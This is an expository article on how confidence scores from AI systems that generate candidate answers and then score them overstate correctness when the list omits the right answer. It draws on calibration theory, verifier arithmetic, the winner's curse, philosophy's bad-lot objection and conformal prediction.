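# Confidence scores over candidate lists that may omit the right answer

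## Generators, scorers and what a confidence score refers to

Many AI systems answer a question in two stages. A generator proposes a finite list of answers, documents or tools, called the candidate set. A scorer then ranks the candidates, or accepts some and rejects others. The generator may be a language model that writes twenty solutions to a maths problem, or a search engine that fetches a hundred passages. The scorer may be a second trained model, the same model with a different prompt, or a count of votes. The system returns the chosen candidate, often with a number that its makers call confidence.

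A confidence score for the top-scoring candidate can mean the probability that it is correct given that the list contains a correct answer (conditional confidence), or the probability that it is correct without that assumption (unconditional confidence). The two are equal if the list always contains a correct answer. If it sometimes doesn't, conditional confidence can be high while unconditional confidence is low, and a user who sees "90%" can't tell which one the system computed.

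*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) formally describes selection-only systems, which must return an answer from their candidate list. Let H be 1 for a question whose list holds at least one correct candidate, and 0 otherwise. The returned answer can be correct only when H is 1, so accuracy over many questions can't exceed the average of H. This bound doesn't assume independence, and it holds even for a perfect scorer. A better scorer brings accuracy closer to the bound, but raising the bound requires new candidates.

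### Four systems with the same shape

In a multiple-choice test, whoever wrote the options is the generator, and the model under test is the scorer. The format does not indicate when the correct answer is missing.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates the candidates itself by drawing n responses independently. A scorer rates each response, and the system returns the highest-rated one. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) compared this method, using a small model and 100 candidates per question, with majority voting, which uses the same pool but returns the final answer that most of the samples share.

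Verifier-guided search applies the scorer earlier, to unfinished answers. The system extends several partial solutions at once, copies the promising ones and drops the rest, so the scorer shapes the candidate set as well as choosing from it. Cheng and colleagues tested one such method, sequential Monte Carlo, and the pool shrank from about 100 distinct answers per question to between 8 and 30, or to 1.55 with one choice of score. The final list can therefore lack the right answer because the search dropped a good line of reasoning halfway, even though the model had started it.

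In retrieval-augmented answering, a retriever fetches documents, a reranker often reorders them, and a language model writes an answer from the best few. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026), a keyword-matching formula called BM25 supplied 100 passages per query and every reranker worked on those 100, so no reranker could promote a passage that BM25 had left out. A full system also makes a second cut when it decides how many of the reordered passages to give the language model, and the answer can be lost there too.

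### Omission, selection error and the word "coverage"

Candidate recall is the probability that the candidate set contains a correct answer. Omission is the event that it contains none. A selection error is a wrong choice from a set that did contain a correct answer. If the candidate lists for 80 of 100 questions contain a correct answer, and the scorer picks it out for 60 of those, the system makes 40 mistakes, 20 of them omissions and 20 selection errors. Better scoring could in principle fix only the selection errors.

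Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, calls the 60 out of 80 conditional selection accuracy. He wants studies to measure it separately from candidate recall (0.80 in the example) and from the accuracy of the returned answer (0.60), because many papers count a question as solved if any of a hundred samples is right, even though users receive only one answer.

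Those papers call candidate recall "coverage", which is confusing because the word has two other technical uses. In work on systems that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions the system answers. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. In conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of answers with a controlled error rate, coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth. Candidate recall is similar, except that a sampled pool is not built to meet a target probability. Separate names avoid the confusion: candidate recall for the sampling sense, answer rate for the share of questions answered, and set coverage for the conformal sense.

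### A worked example

Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and A is correct. If the generator leaves A out, the scorer must spread all of its probability over B, C and D. To keep their proportions, it divides each of their probabilities by their total, 0.45.

| Answer | All four on the list | A missing |
|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.55 | – |
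| B | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.11 |

B's score has more than doubled without any new evidence for B, and its odds against C are three to one in both columns. The 0.67 is valid as a conditional confidence, meaning that B has a two-in-three chance if the answer is one of B, C and D. The unconditional confidence is still 0.30, which is 0.67 times the 0.45 chance that the shortened list contains the right answer. If the starting probabilities are accurate and the generator drops the most likely answer every time, then over a hundred such questions the system would display 67% on each and be right about 30 times.

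The arithmetic assumes that the omission carries no information. If a retriever almost always finds the right document but doesn't return A, the omission is some reason to doubt A, so part of B's rise is justified. The size of that part depends on the generator's reliability, which can't be read from the scores on the list.

When options are removed from a list, the standard rule is to keep the remaining options' probabilities in the same proportions. *JevBench* (2026), a set of consistency tests for models that output probabilities over supplied options, derives the same rule from the principle that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't matter. The principle goes back to a choice axiom that Luce published in 1959, under which the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) points out that the softmax, the function that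 usually turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, has this property.

The rule holds only loosely for real models. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that it failed for both models tested. The researchers used each model's answers to two-option questions to predict the right option's probability on a long list, and the predictions missed the measured value by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. So 0.67 is an idealised figure, and an actual scorer might give a noticeably higher or lower one.

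A none option is an explicit choice or internal state for "no listed candidate is correct". If the example included one, A's 0.55 could move to it and B could stay at 0.30.

### What gets called confidence

At least five different quantities go by the name, and they behave differently when every candidate is bad.

| Score | Where it comes from | Must it sum to one over the list? | Can every candidate score low? |
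|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over options | Raw scores, exponentiated and divided by their total | Yes | No lower than 1/n for the top one of n |
| Vote share | Fraction of samples giving the same answer | Yes, over the distinct answers | Only if the votes scatter |
| Verifier score | A trained model's rating of each candidate | No | Yes for an accept/reject verifier; for many reward models "low" has no fixed meaning |
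| Stated percentage | A number the model writes when asked | No, unless someone rescales it | Yes |
| Yes/no probability | Weight on "yes" against "no" for one candidate | No | Yes |

The softmax gives option i the share $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where the z's are raw scores. Adding the same constant to every raw score doesn't change the shares, so raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same shares (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) as raw scores of −8, −9 and −10. If the lower scores meant that every option was poor, the shares no longer show it. Engineers still have a reason to normalise, because in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) normalised option probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than raw probabilities did, for all five models and on every task. But the tasks included news-topic classification and yes/no questions, where the list of options is complete by design.

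A vote share of 0.8 means that four samples in five agreed on an answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) describes vote share as a coarse agreement statistic, since with five samples it can only move in steps of a fifth. Reading it as a probability of being correct assumes that a model samples each answer at a rate equal to the probability of being correct that it would honestly give that answer if asked. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) states this assumption and notes that the literature usually leaves it implicit. Vote share gives a useful warning when sixteen samples produce sixteen different answers, each with a share of 0.06, but a mistake repeated in all sixteen samples gets a share of 1.0.

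Emadi divides verifiers into selectors, which pick one candidate out of several, and checkers, which accept or reject candidates one at a time. A checker can therefore reject the whole list. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a checker by how often it accepts a correct candidate and how often it accepts a wrong one, which is its false-accept rate. When the list omits the right answer, only the false-accept rate matters, because there is no correct candidate to accept.

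Many systems use a reward model as the verifier. Reward models commonly learn from pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the model's scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give 0.88, and so do 103 and 101, because training fixes only the differences between scores. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, a single reward score therefore isn't a probability that the response is correct, and an application that needs that probability must add a separate calibration step.

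Stated percentages most resemble ordinary human confidence. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, with 25 standing for a blind guess. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking for a number for every option instead, and rescaling the numbers when they didn't add up to one. Rescaling is harmless if the right option is present, but otherwise it can discard the most useful information in the response. For example, it turns stated values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which removes the 0.60 of doubt in the original response.

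The yes/no probability comes from showing a model one candidate and asking whether it is correct. This probability is also normalised, but over "yes" and "no" rather than over the candidates, so ten bad answers can all receive 0.05. Scores can differ greatly between the two framings. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave a commercial decision model ten passages for a question about two tennis players. One relevant passage received 0.93 in the list and 0.31 when he asked about it alone.

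These last two scores can be low for every candidate, but they may not be in practice. Matta and colleagues took 1,500 short factual questions, sampled sixteen answers to each from a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, and added up the confidence across the distinct answers. At most one answer can be right, so the total should be one. It was off by an average of 5.06 for stated confidence and 4.13 for yes/no probabilities. A total can't fall below zero, so it can be at most one too low, and errors this large must be overshoots. The model had given near-certainty to several incompatible answers at once.

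### Ranking well and being right about the number

A score is calibrated if, among all answers that receive 0.8, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the departures from this into one figure. It sorts n answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score $\bar p_b$ and the share correct $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|$$

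The hundred questions of the worked example, all at 0.67 with 30 correct, have an ECE of 0.37.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it but can make calibration much worse. Conversely, Matta and colleagues show that giving every question a score equal to the model's overall accuracy produces zero calibration error but no information about which answers to trust.

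Dinzinger and colleagues asked one model whether each passage was relevant to a query, under a fairly loose definition of relevance, and then whether the passage answered the query. On the same collections, ranking quality barely changed, from 62.7 to 62.2 on a 100-point scale, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.224 to 0.075. A buyer comparing rankings would have noticed no difference between the prompts, even though they produced quite different scores for anyone applying a cutoff at 0.5.

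They also tried to correct several rerankers' probabilities with a calibration fitted on a dataset that has about one relevant passage per query. The corrected probabilities were far too low on collections with many more relevant passages. A calibration depends on the base rate in the data used to fit it, and leaving the answer out of some lists changes that rate. A scorer calibrated on lists that always contain the answer is therefore likely to be overconfident on lists that sometimes don't.

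Some ranking measures exclude questions whose candidate lists omit the right answer. For example, Cheng and colleagues compute AUROC within each question, which requires at least one correct and one wrong candidate.

Jiang and colleagues give an algebraic reason why a measure that helps judge the top candidate can be worse at detecting that the right answer is missing. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of a level shared by the whole list and a part specific to that candidate. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest cancels the shared level. This helps in judging whether the top candidate is correct, because the level may vary between questions for irrelevant reasons. But the level can also reflect how well the whole list fits the question, and comparing the candidates with each other cannot recover that information. In their tests on retrieving scientific abstracts,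 the gap between the top two scores was better than the raw top score at indicating whether the first result was correct, but worse at indicating whether the list contained any relevant abstract.

The difference between conditional and unconditional confidence matters most for abstention, where a system withholds its answer if the score is under some threshold, because the decision depends on the score's absolute value. In the worked example, a system with a threshold of 0.5 would return B if it used the conditional confidence of 0.67, but withhold it if it used the unconditional confidence of 0.30.

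Even with an ideal confidence score, a system that is right on a share p of all questions and answers only a share c of them can't exceed an accuracy of p/c on the ones it answers. Jiang and colleagues apply this limit to eight small language models that rank the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. If these models answered only the tenth of cases where they were most confident, their accuracy on those cases could be at most 46%.

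## Theory: why a missing answer raises confidence in a wrong one

### The recall identity

For a question x, let R be the event that the candidate set contains a correct answer, and C the event that the returned answer is correct. C never happens without R, so the probability of C equals the probability of C and R together, which splits into two factors:

$$P(C \mid x) = P(C \mid R, x)\,P(R \mid x)$$

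The left side is unconditional confidence. The right side is conditional confidence times the probability, for this question, that the set contains a correct answer. In the example with answers A to D, the two factors were 0.67 and 0.45, which gave 0.30. The identity holds for any scorer, and it caps unconditional confidence at P(R | x). If there is a 40% chance that the right answer is on the list, nobody should be more than 40% confident in the top candidate, however good the ranking. A system that displays conditional confidence as the chance of being right in effect sets P(R | x) to 1.

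Engineers rarely know P(R | x), but they can estimate its average by taking questions with known answers and measuring the fraction of lists that contain the right one. Multiplying every score by this average recall can make confidence match accuracy overall while leaving it wrong for particular groups of questions. Suppose the list always contains the answer for half the questions, contains it 20% of the time for the other half, and conditional confidence is an accurate 0.9 throughout. Average recall is 0.6, so every question gets a corrected score of 0.54. Overall accuracy is also 54%, so the expected calibration error is zero, but the system is right 90% of the time on the first half and 18% on the second.

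Even the mean comes out right only if the two factors are uncorrelated across questions. With c for conditional confidence and r for recall,

$$E[cr] = E[c]\,E[r] + \mathrm{Cov}(c, r).$$

If c is 0.5 instead of 0.9 on the low-recall half, true accuracy is 50%, while the corrected scores average 42%.

Predicting recall from a model's average success rate is misleading in the same way. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a small open model solved a set of maths problems on 27% of tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would put a correct answer in the candidate set 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

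### Scores without a zero point

A scorer could in principle warn of an omission by scoring every candidate low, but the softmax hides a drop that all the candidates share. A constant k added to every raw score cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+k}} = \frac{e^{k}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{k}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter likewise, so anyone fitting such a model has to set the scores' overall level by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, so a list of ten excellent answers and a list of ten terrible ones would both average zero.

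Reward models are trained by logistic regression on score differences between responses to the same prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so the scores for each prompt can shift by a different constant. For example, adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another wouldn't change any predicted preference. A reward of 2 may therefore mean different things on different questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses to different prompts, which would fix the scores for those prompts relative to each other and leave one arbitrary constant for the whole model. A trained reward model may still give lower scores to lists with no right answer, but the usual training objective doesn't require it.

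Adding a "none of these" option with a fixed raw score of 0 gives the candidates' raw scores a reference point. With candidates at 2, 1 and 0, the top one gets a probability of 0.61, but with candidates at −8, −9 and −10, it gets only 0.0003 and "none of these" gets nearly all the probability. This works only if training has made the overall level of the raw scores informative, which requires examples where the right answer is absent.

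Relative scoring ignores the overall quality of the candidates, which is sensible when a set number must be chosen. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, simulated choosing 10 candidates out of 100 while the average quality of the pool drifted unnoticed. Taking the top ten captured 96% of the best achievable quality at every level of drift. With a fixed quality threshold, the share fell from 85% to 64%, mostly because the threshold left places unfilled. But when the right number of answers may be zero, the system has to take overall quality into account.

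### What more samples do to an imperfect verifier

A verifier that accepts or rejects candidates one at a time can reject the whole list, but each extra candidate is another chance to accept a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for the result. A generator draws N samples, each correct with probability p, independently once the question is fixed. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false-accept rate. The system returns a random accepted sample, or nothing if there is none, which counts as a failure. Let $a = tp$ be the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and $s = a + f(1-p)$ the chance that it is accepted at all. Then the probability of returning a correct answer is

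$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. The fraction a/s is the chance that an accepted sample is correct, and it doesn't depend on N. More samples make the system more likely to return an answer, so accuracy on the question rises towards a/s but never exceeds it.

The ceiling can be low even with a good verifier. If t = 0.9, f = 0.05, and the generator gets a question right once in a hundred tries, a thousand samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, but a/s is only 0.15. By the same arithmetic, Bayes' theorem, an accurate medical test produces mostly false alarms when the disease is rare.

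On a question the generator can never solve, p and a are zero, but the system still returns a wrong answer with probability $1-(1-f)^N$, which approaches 1 as N grows. Suppose half of all questions are like this, and on the other half each sample is correct with probability p = 0.5. With the same verifier, the solvable half has a = 0.45, s = 0.475 and a ceiling of 94.7%.

| Samples per question | Correct, out of all questions | Answer rate | Correct, out of answered questions | Impossible questions answered |
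|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 26.3% | 85.7% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 43.8% | 55.5% | 78.9% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 47.1% | 66.5% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 32 | 47.4% | 90.3% | 52.4% | 80.6% |

Going from 1 sample to 32 raises accuracy over all questions from about 22% to 47%, but the share of returned answers that are correct falls from about 86% to 52%. Candidate recall also rises, from 25% to 50%. From 8 samples to 32, accuracy gains only 0.27 percentage points, and almost every additional answer is to a question the generator can't solve. At 32 samples, the system gives 43 wrong answers per 100 questions, and in 40 of those cases the candidate list omits the right answer.

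A user who relies on the verifier's approval can't tell these settings apart, because every returned answer has passed the same check. Reporting the number of approvals would help. With 32 samples, the verifier accepts about 15 on a typical solvable question and 1 or 2 on an impossible one, so the count is good evidence of whether the right answer is missing. This holds only if the samples and the verifier's errors are independent. If the generator keeps repeating a mistake that the verifier accepts, an impossible question can also get 15 approvals.

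False accepts lower accuracy by at most N times the average false-accept rate, compared with a verifier that has the same t but never accepts a wrong answer. The loss is therefore limited when N is small. With f = 0.05 and two samples, it is at most ten percentage points.

Many systems return the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. For the chosen candidate to be right, it must be correct and the other N − 1 must all score lower. If Y is the score of a random correct candidate and H(y) is the share of all candidates scoring below y, the probability of success is

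$$P_N = N\,p\,E\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right],$$

provided ties never occur. As N grows, only the very top of the score range matters, and P_N approaches the share of candidates there that are correct.

The top-score rule's ceiling can be higher or lower than a/s. Suppose a verifier grades answers from 1 to 10, accepting grades of 9 and 10 gives the same t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and p is 0.5. If 20% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones get a 10, the top-score rule has a ceiling of 99.5%. If 2% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones get a 10, its ceiling is 67%. Picking at random among accepted answers has a ceiling of 94.7% in both cases. A verifier's overall error rates therefore don't determine how well it selects answers, and a few wrong answers graded 10 can lower the ceiling a lot. Without a threshold, the top-score rule also answers every impossible question from the first sample onwards.

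### Why the winning score is too high

Adding a threshold to the top-score rule helps less than one might expect, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overrates the prize wins it. If N candidates are equally good, their scores differ only through error, so the most overrated one wins. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, its score is too high by $\sigma m_N$ on average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The value of $m_N$ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

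Suppose wrong answers get scores that average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, all of it noise, and the system withholds anything below 0.50. A single wrong answer gets through 9% of the time. Among sixteen independent wrong answers, the highest score averages a little over 0.56 and clears the threshold 78% of the time. Someone who tuned the threshold on single answers would therefore greatly underestimate how often a wrong answer gets through from such a list.

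When candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects a real difference. Arbuzov writes λ for the share of score variance that comes from true quality, and the average overestimate is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,m_N$. If a list has lost its one good answer and the rest are about equally wrong, λ is near zero and the overestimate is near its maximum. Omitting the best candidate can therefore make the winner's score less trustworthy.

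Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same correction with an extra term for error shared by all candidates. Shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, but it stays in the winner's score. They also show that the curse can arise with a single bad candidate if a system accepts a change only when it appears to help. If a change does harm by an amount e, and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the change looks beneficial about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53e on average.

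Their experiments used language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These scores rate instructions and are averaged over many questions, so the figures don't apply directly to a verifier rating single answers. But they show that the effect can be large in ordinary use and that more precise scoring shrinks it.

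### Why unanimous votes can be weak evidence

Averaging several judges is the obvious way to reduce noise, but it leaves whatever errors the judges share. If each pair of judges has biases correlated at ρ, k judges remove as much bias as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Arbuzov gives the case of twelve judges correlated at 0.9, which count as about 1.1. Their random noise still averages out, to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's verdicts become much more consistent while remaining almost as biased as before.

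A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose one candidate in ten is correct, and five judges each accept correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. If the judges err independently, five acceptances are 243 times likelier for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so a candidate they all accept has a 96% chance of being correct. But if 10% of wrong answers are plausible enough to fool every judge, unanimous acceptance is at most ten times likelier for a correct answer. The candidate's chance of being correct is then at most 53%, however many judges there are. The overlap in errors was worse on one maths benchmark, where a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

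Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can make a verifier worse. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other 40%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority over very many calls accepts 60%, because the vote accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. If the acceptance rate for correct answers stays at 90% and p is 0.4, the ceiling a/s falls from 56% to 50%. Voting lowers the ceiling when it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. The ceiling rises instead if repeated calls recover enough correct answers that a single call would have rejected.

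The same reasoning applies to votes among samples. Samples from one model share its errors, so if the model strongly favors one wrong answer, all sixteen samples will give that answer. The right answer is then missing from the candidate set, and the vote for the wrong one is unanimous.

### Losing the answer during a search

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and at each step a verifier-guided search keeps the correct path with probability 0.95, given that it has survived so far. The correct path then reaches the final list with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the scorer picks the correct path 90% of the time when it is on the list, the system is right about 54% of the time, while its conditional confidence is still 90%. For the correct path to survive all ten steps 95% of the time, each step would have to keep it about 99.5% of the time.

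The 60% applies when the risk is the same at every step. A scorer that consistently underrates a certain kind of argument may drop the correct paths that use it at the first step and rarely drop the others after that. If those paths make up 5% of the correct ones and the search loses no others, overall survival is 95%, and the losses are concentrated on questions that need that kind of argument. Having several correct paths would help too, but only if at least one lacks the feature that the scorer underrates.

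Repeated pruning also makes the final choice harder. Arbuzov notes that candidates who pass an early screen are more alike in quality than those in the original pool, so noise accounts for more of the difference between their later scores. The wrong paths still in the search at step ten have received scores that were too high several times. If the same model scores every step, it may make the same error each time.

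### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have discussed this problem for decades in debates about inference to the best explanation, the rule of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the rule can only rank hypotheses somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". He argued that to believe the best member of a set is more likely true than not, one must already believe that the set more likely than not contains the truth. The recall identity gives the same condition, since unconditional confidence can't exceed one half unless P(R | x) does. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues say in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the inference needs an additional premise, even if best explanations are generally true.

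Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, replied that critics who raise the objection blame a form of inference for bad inputs. Modus ponens (if p then q; p; therefore q) can also lead from false premises to false conclusions, and nobody counts that against it. On his view, we should judge a rule by whether it leads from good inputs to good conclusions, and a list without a true hypothesis is a bad input. He allows that critics can still attack particular inferences by arguing that they started from bad lists.

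In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén answers that the analogy fails because the hypotheses on the list aren't premises. In an example he adapts from van Fraassen, someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They consider an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three. The premises are the evidence and the claim that the prank explains it best among the hypotheses considered. Both are true, but the conclusion that it was a prank is very improbable, because nobody considered a mouse. Modus ponens can't go from true premises to an improbable conclusion in this way.

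Dellsén also argues that Schupbach's standard is too generous. Suppose a source has proposed ten hypotheses and nine have turned out false. If we may assume that at least one of the ten is true, the remaining hypothesis must be true, so we would trust the source because its other nine hypotheses were wrong.

When a system generates candidate answers and then scores them, Schupbach's standard is a fair test of the scorer, which can only score the answers it receives. But users receive the output of the whole system, so Dellsén's complaint is the one that matters to them.

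A natural fix is to require that the best explanation also be good enough. Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, doubts that a simple quality threshold can do this, because explanatory virtues are comparative. We can fairly easily say that a sun-centred model of the planets is simpler than an earth-centred one, but we have no scale for measuring the simplicity of either. Softmax has a similar problem, because its raw scores have no zero point. Dellsén proposes that a hypothesis becomes good enough gradually, as evidence accumulates and serious attempts to find a better one fail.

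Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, applies the requirement earlier, when people draw up the list. His example is a man who finds a mess in the kitchen, suspects the roommate he is angry with, and never thinks of the other. The suspicion is plausible and has no rival in his mind, so it passes a test of minimum quality, but he isn't justified in believing it. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses doesn't help, since he could think of seven before the one that matters. Davey instead requires the winner to be the best of all the easily available explanations, including those the man would find if he thought more calmly or asked a knowledgeable friend.

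Both proposals suggest that the thoroughness of the search matters, and that drawing more samples from one generator is a poor way to search. In the worked case, going from 8 samples to 32 would have quadrupled the effort by one measure but found nothing new on the impossible questions. Using a different generator or searching other documents would be a better test.

### Leaving room for "something else"

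Bayesian statisticians use a more formal device, the catch-all hypothesis, to represent everything not on the list. *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which George Barnard objected that probabilities should sum to one only over all possible hypotheses, which nobody can list in full. Leonard Savage replied that one can complete any list by adding "something else". Barnard asked what the probability of heads is, given "something else". Nobody can calculate how strongly the evidence supports "something else" because that probability is unknown.

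Dennis Lindley thought the worry was irrelevant, since everyone understands that the probabilities are conditional on the listed hypotheses. Egon Pearson replied that statisticians start out knowing this, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Barnard added that a probability of one third on one list needn't be comparable with one third on another, because the two depend on different assumptions. Applying one abstention threshold to conditional confidences from many questions makes that comparison.

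In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) give the catch-all a probability τ and multiply the probability of each listed hypothesis by 1 − τ. This is the recall identity again, with τ as the probability of omission. The ratios between the listed hypotheses' probabilities don't depend on τ.

In one example, a food inspector believes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. With equal starting probabilities, she should be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. But a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about three times in ten thousand. She should be nearly certain only because a careful kitchen is even less likely to produce that result.

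She then wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she had given that a probability of 1% at the start and split the rest equally between the two kitchens, its probability would now be about 98%. The careless kitchen would drop to under 2%, although it would still be about three million times as probable as the careful one.

Wenmackers and Romeijn leave τ and the probability of the evidence under the catch-all as symbols without values, because by definition nobody has worked out what the unlisted theories predict. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that their scheme loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

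The builder of an AI system is better placed than the inspector, because there can be a record of past lists. Suppose that, on questions with known answers, 10% of lists omit the answer. Suppose also that scores as poor as those on the current list occur for 60% of lists with an omission and 5% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of omission for the current question is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57.$$

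For this question, multiplying conditional confidence by the remaining 0.43 gives a better estimate than multiplying it by the average recall of 0.90. This holds as long as new questions resemble those in the record and the scores still reflect the overall level of the list.

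## Statistical guarantees for answer sets built from samples

Conformal prediction uses a record of past questions with known answers to return a set of answers to each new question, and guarantees that a chosen share of the sets, say 90%, will contain a correct one. Statisticians developed the method for fixed lists of labels, which always include the correct label. When the list is a few dozen answers sampled from a language model, the share can fall far below 90%, mostly because some lists contain no correct answer.

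### Split conformal prediction on a fixed list

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction. Suppose a model gives a probability to every option on a fixed list, and its user will tolerate a miss rate of α.

1. Collect n questions with known answers that the model did not train on. These form the calibration set.
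2. Give each calibration question a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the model did on it. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every option whose own score (1 minus its probability) is at or below the threshold.

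With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25. In the earlier example, where A, B, C and D had probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set would be A and B.

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that the new question could equally well have been any of the calibration questions. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. If scores never tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

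This argument holds regardless of the model's quality. A poor model gets a high threshold and large sets, and in the worst case the set is the whole list, which always contains the answer. But the 90% is an average, so a system that covers 99% of easy questions and 81% of an equal number of hard ones meets the target.

### What breaks when the list is a sample

A model that answers in free text has no complete list of candidate answers, so the system samples answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats the groups as its list. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* that if every sample for a calibration question is wrong, the true answer has no score. The second step then fails.

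One way to handle calibration questions with no correct sample is to give them an infinite score. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, shows that the threshold becomes infinite once there are (n+1)α such questions. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, ten are enough. The system then returns every sampled answer for every question, and still misses the correct answer whenever it was not sampled.

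ConU, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, scores each sampled answer by how often the model gave it and how well it agrees with the other samples, then calibrates on the score of the correct sample. According to *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026), this requires a correct sample for every calibration question and assumes one for every new question. Like conditional confidence, a 90% guarantee of this kind applies only when the candidates include a correct answer. If candidate recall is 60%, actual set coverage is between 54% and 60% by the recall identity.

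Conformal Language Modeling (Quach et al., 2024) varies the number of samples. It draws answers one at a time, keeps those that are good enough and different enough from the ones already kept, and stops when the set's estimated quality is high enough. Calibration looks for cutoffs for answer quality, difference and set quality that together meet the target. If it finds none, the method abstains on every question.

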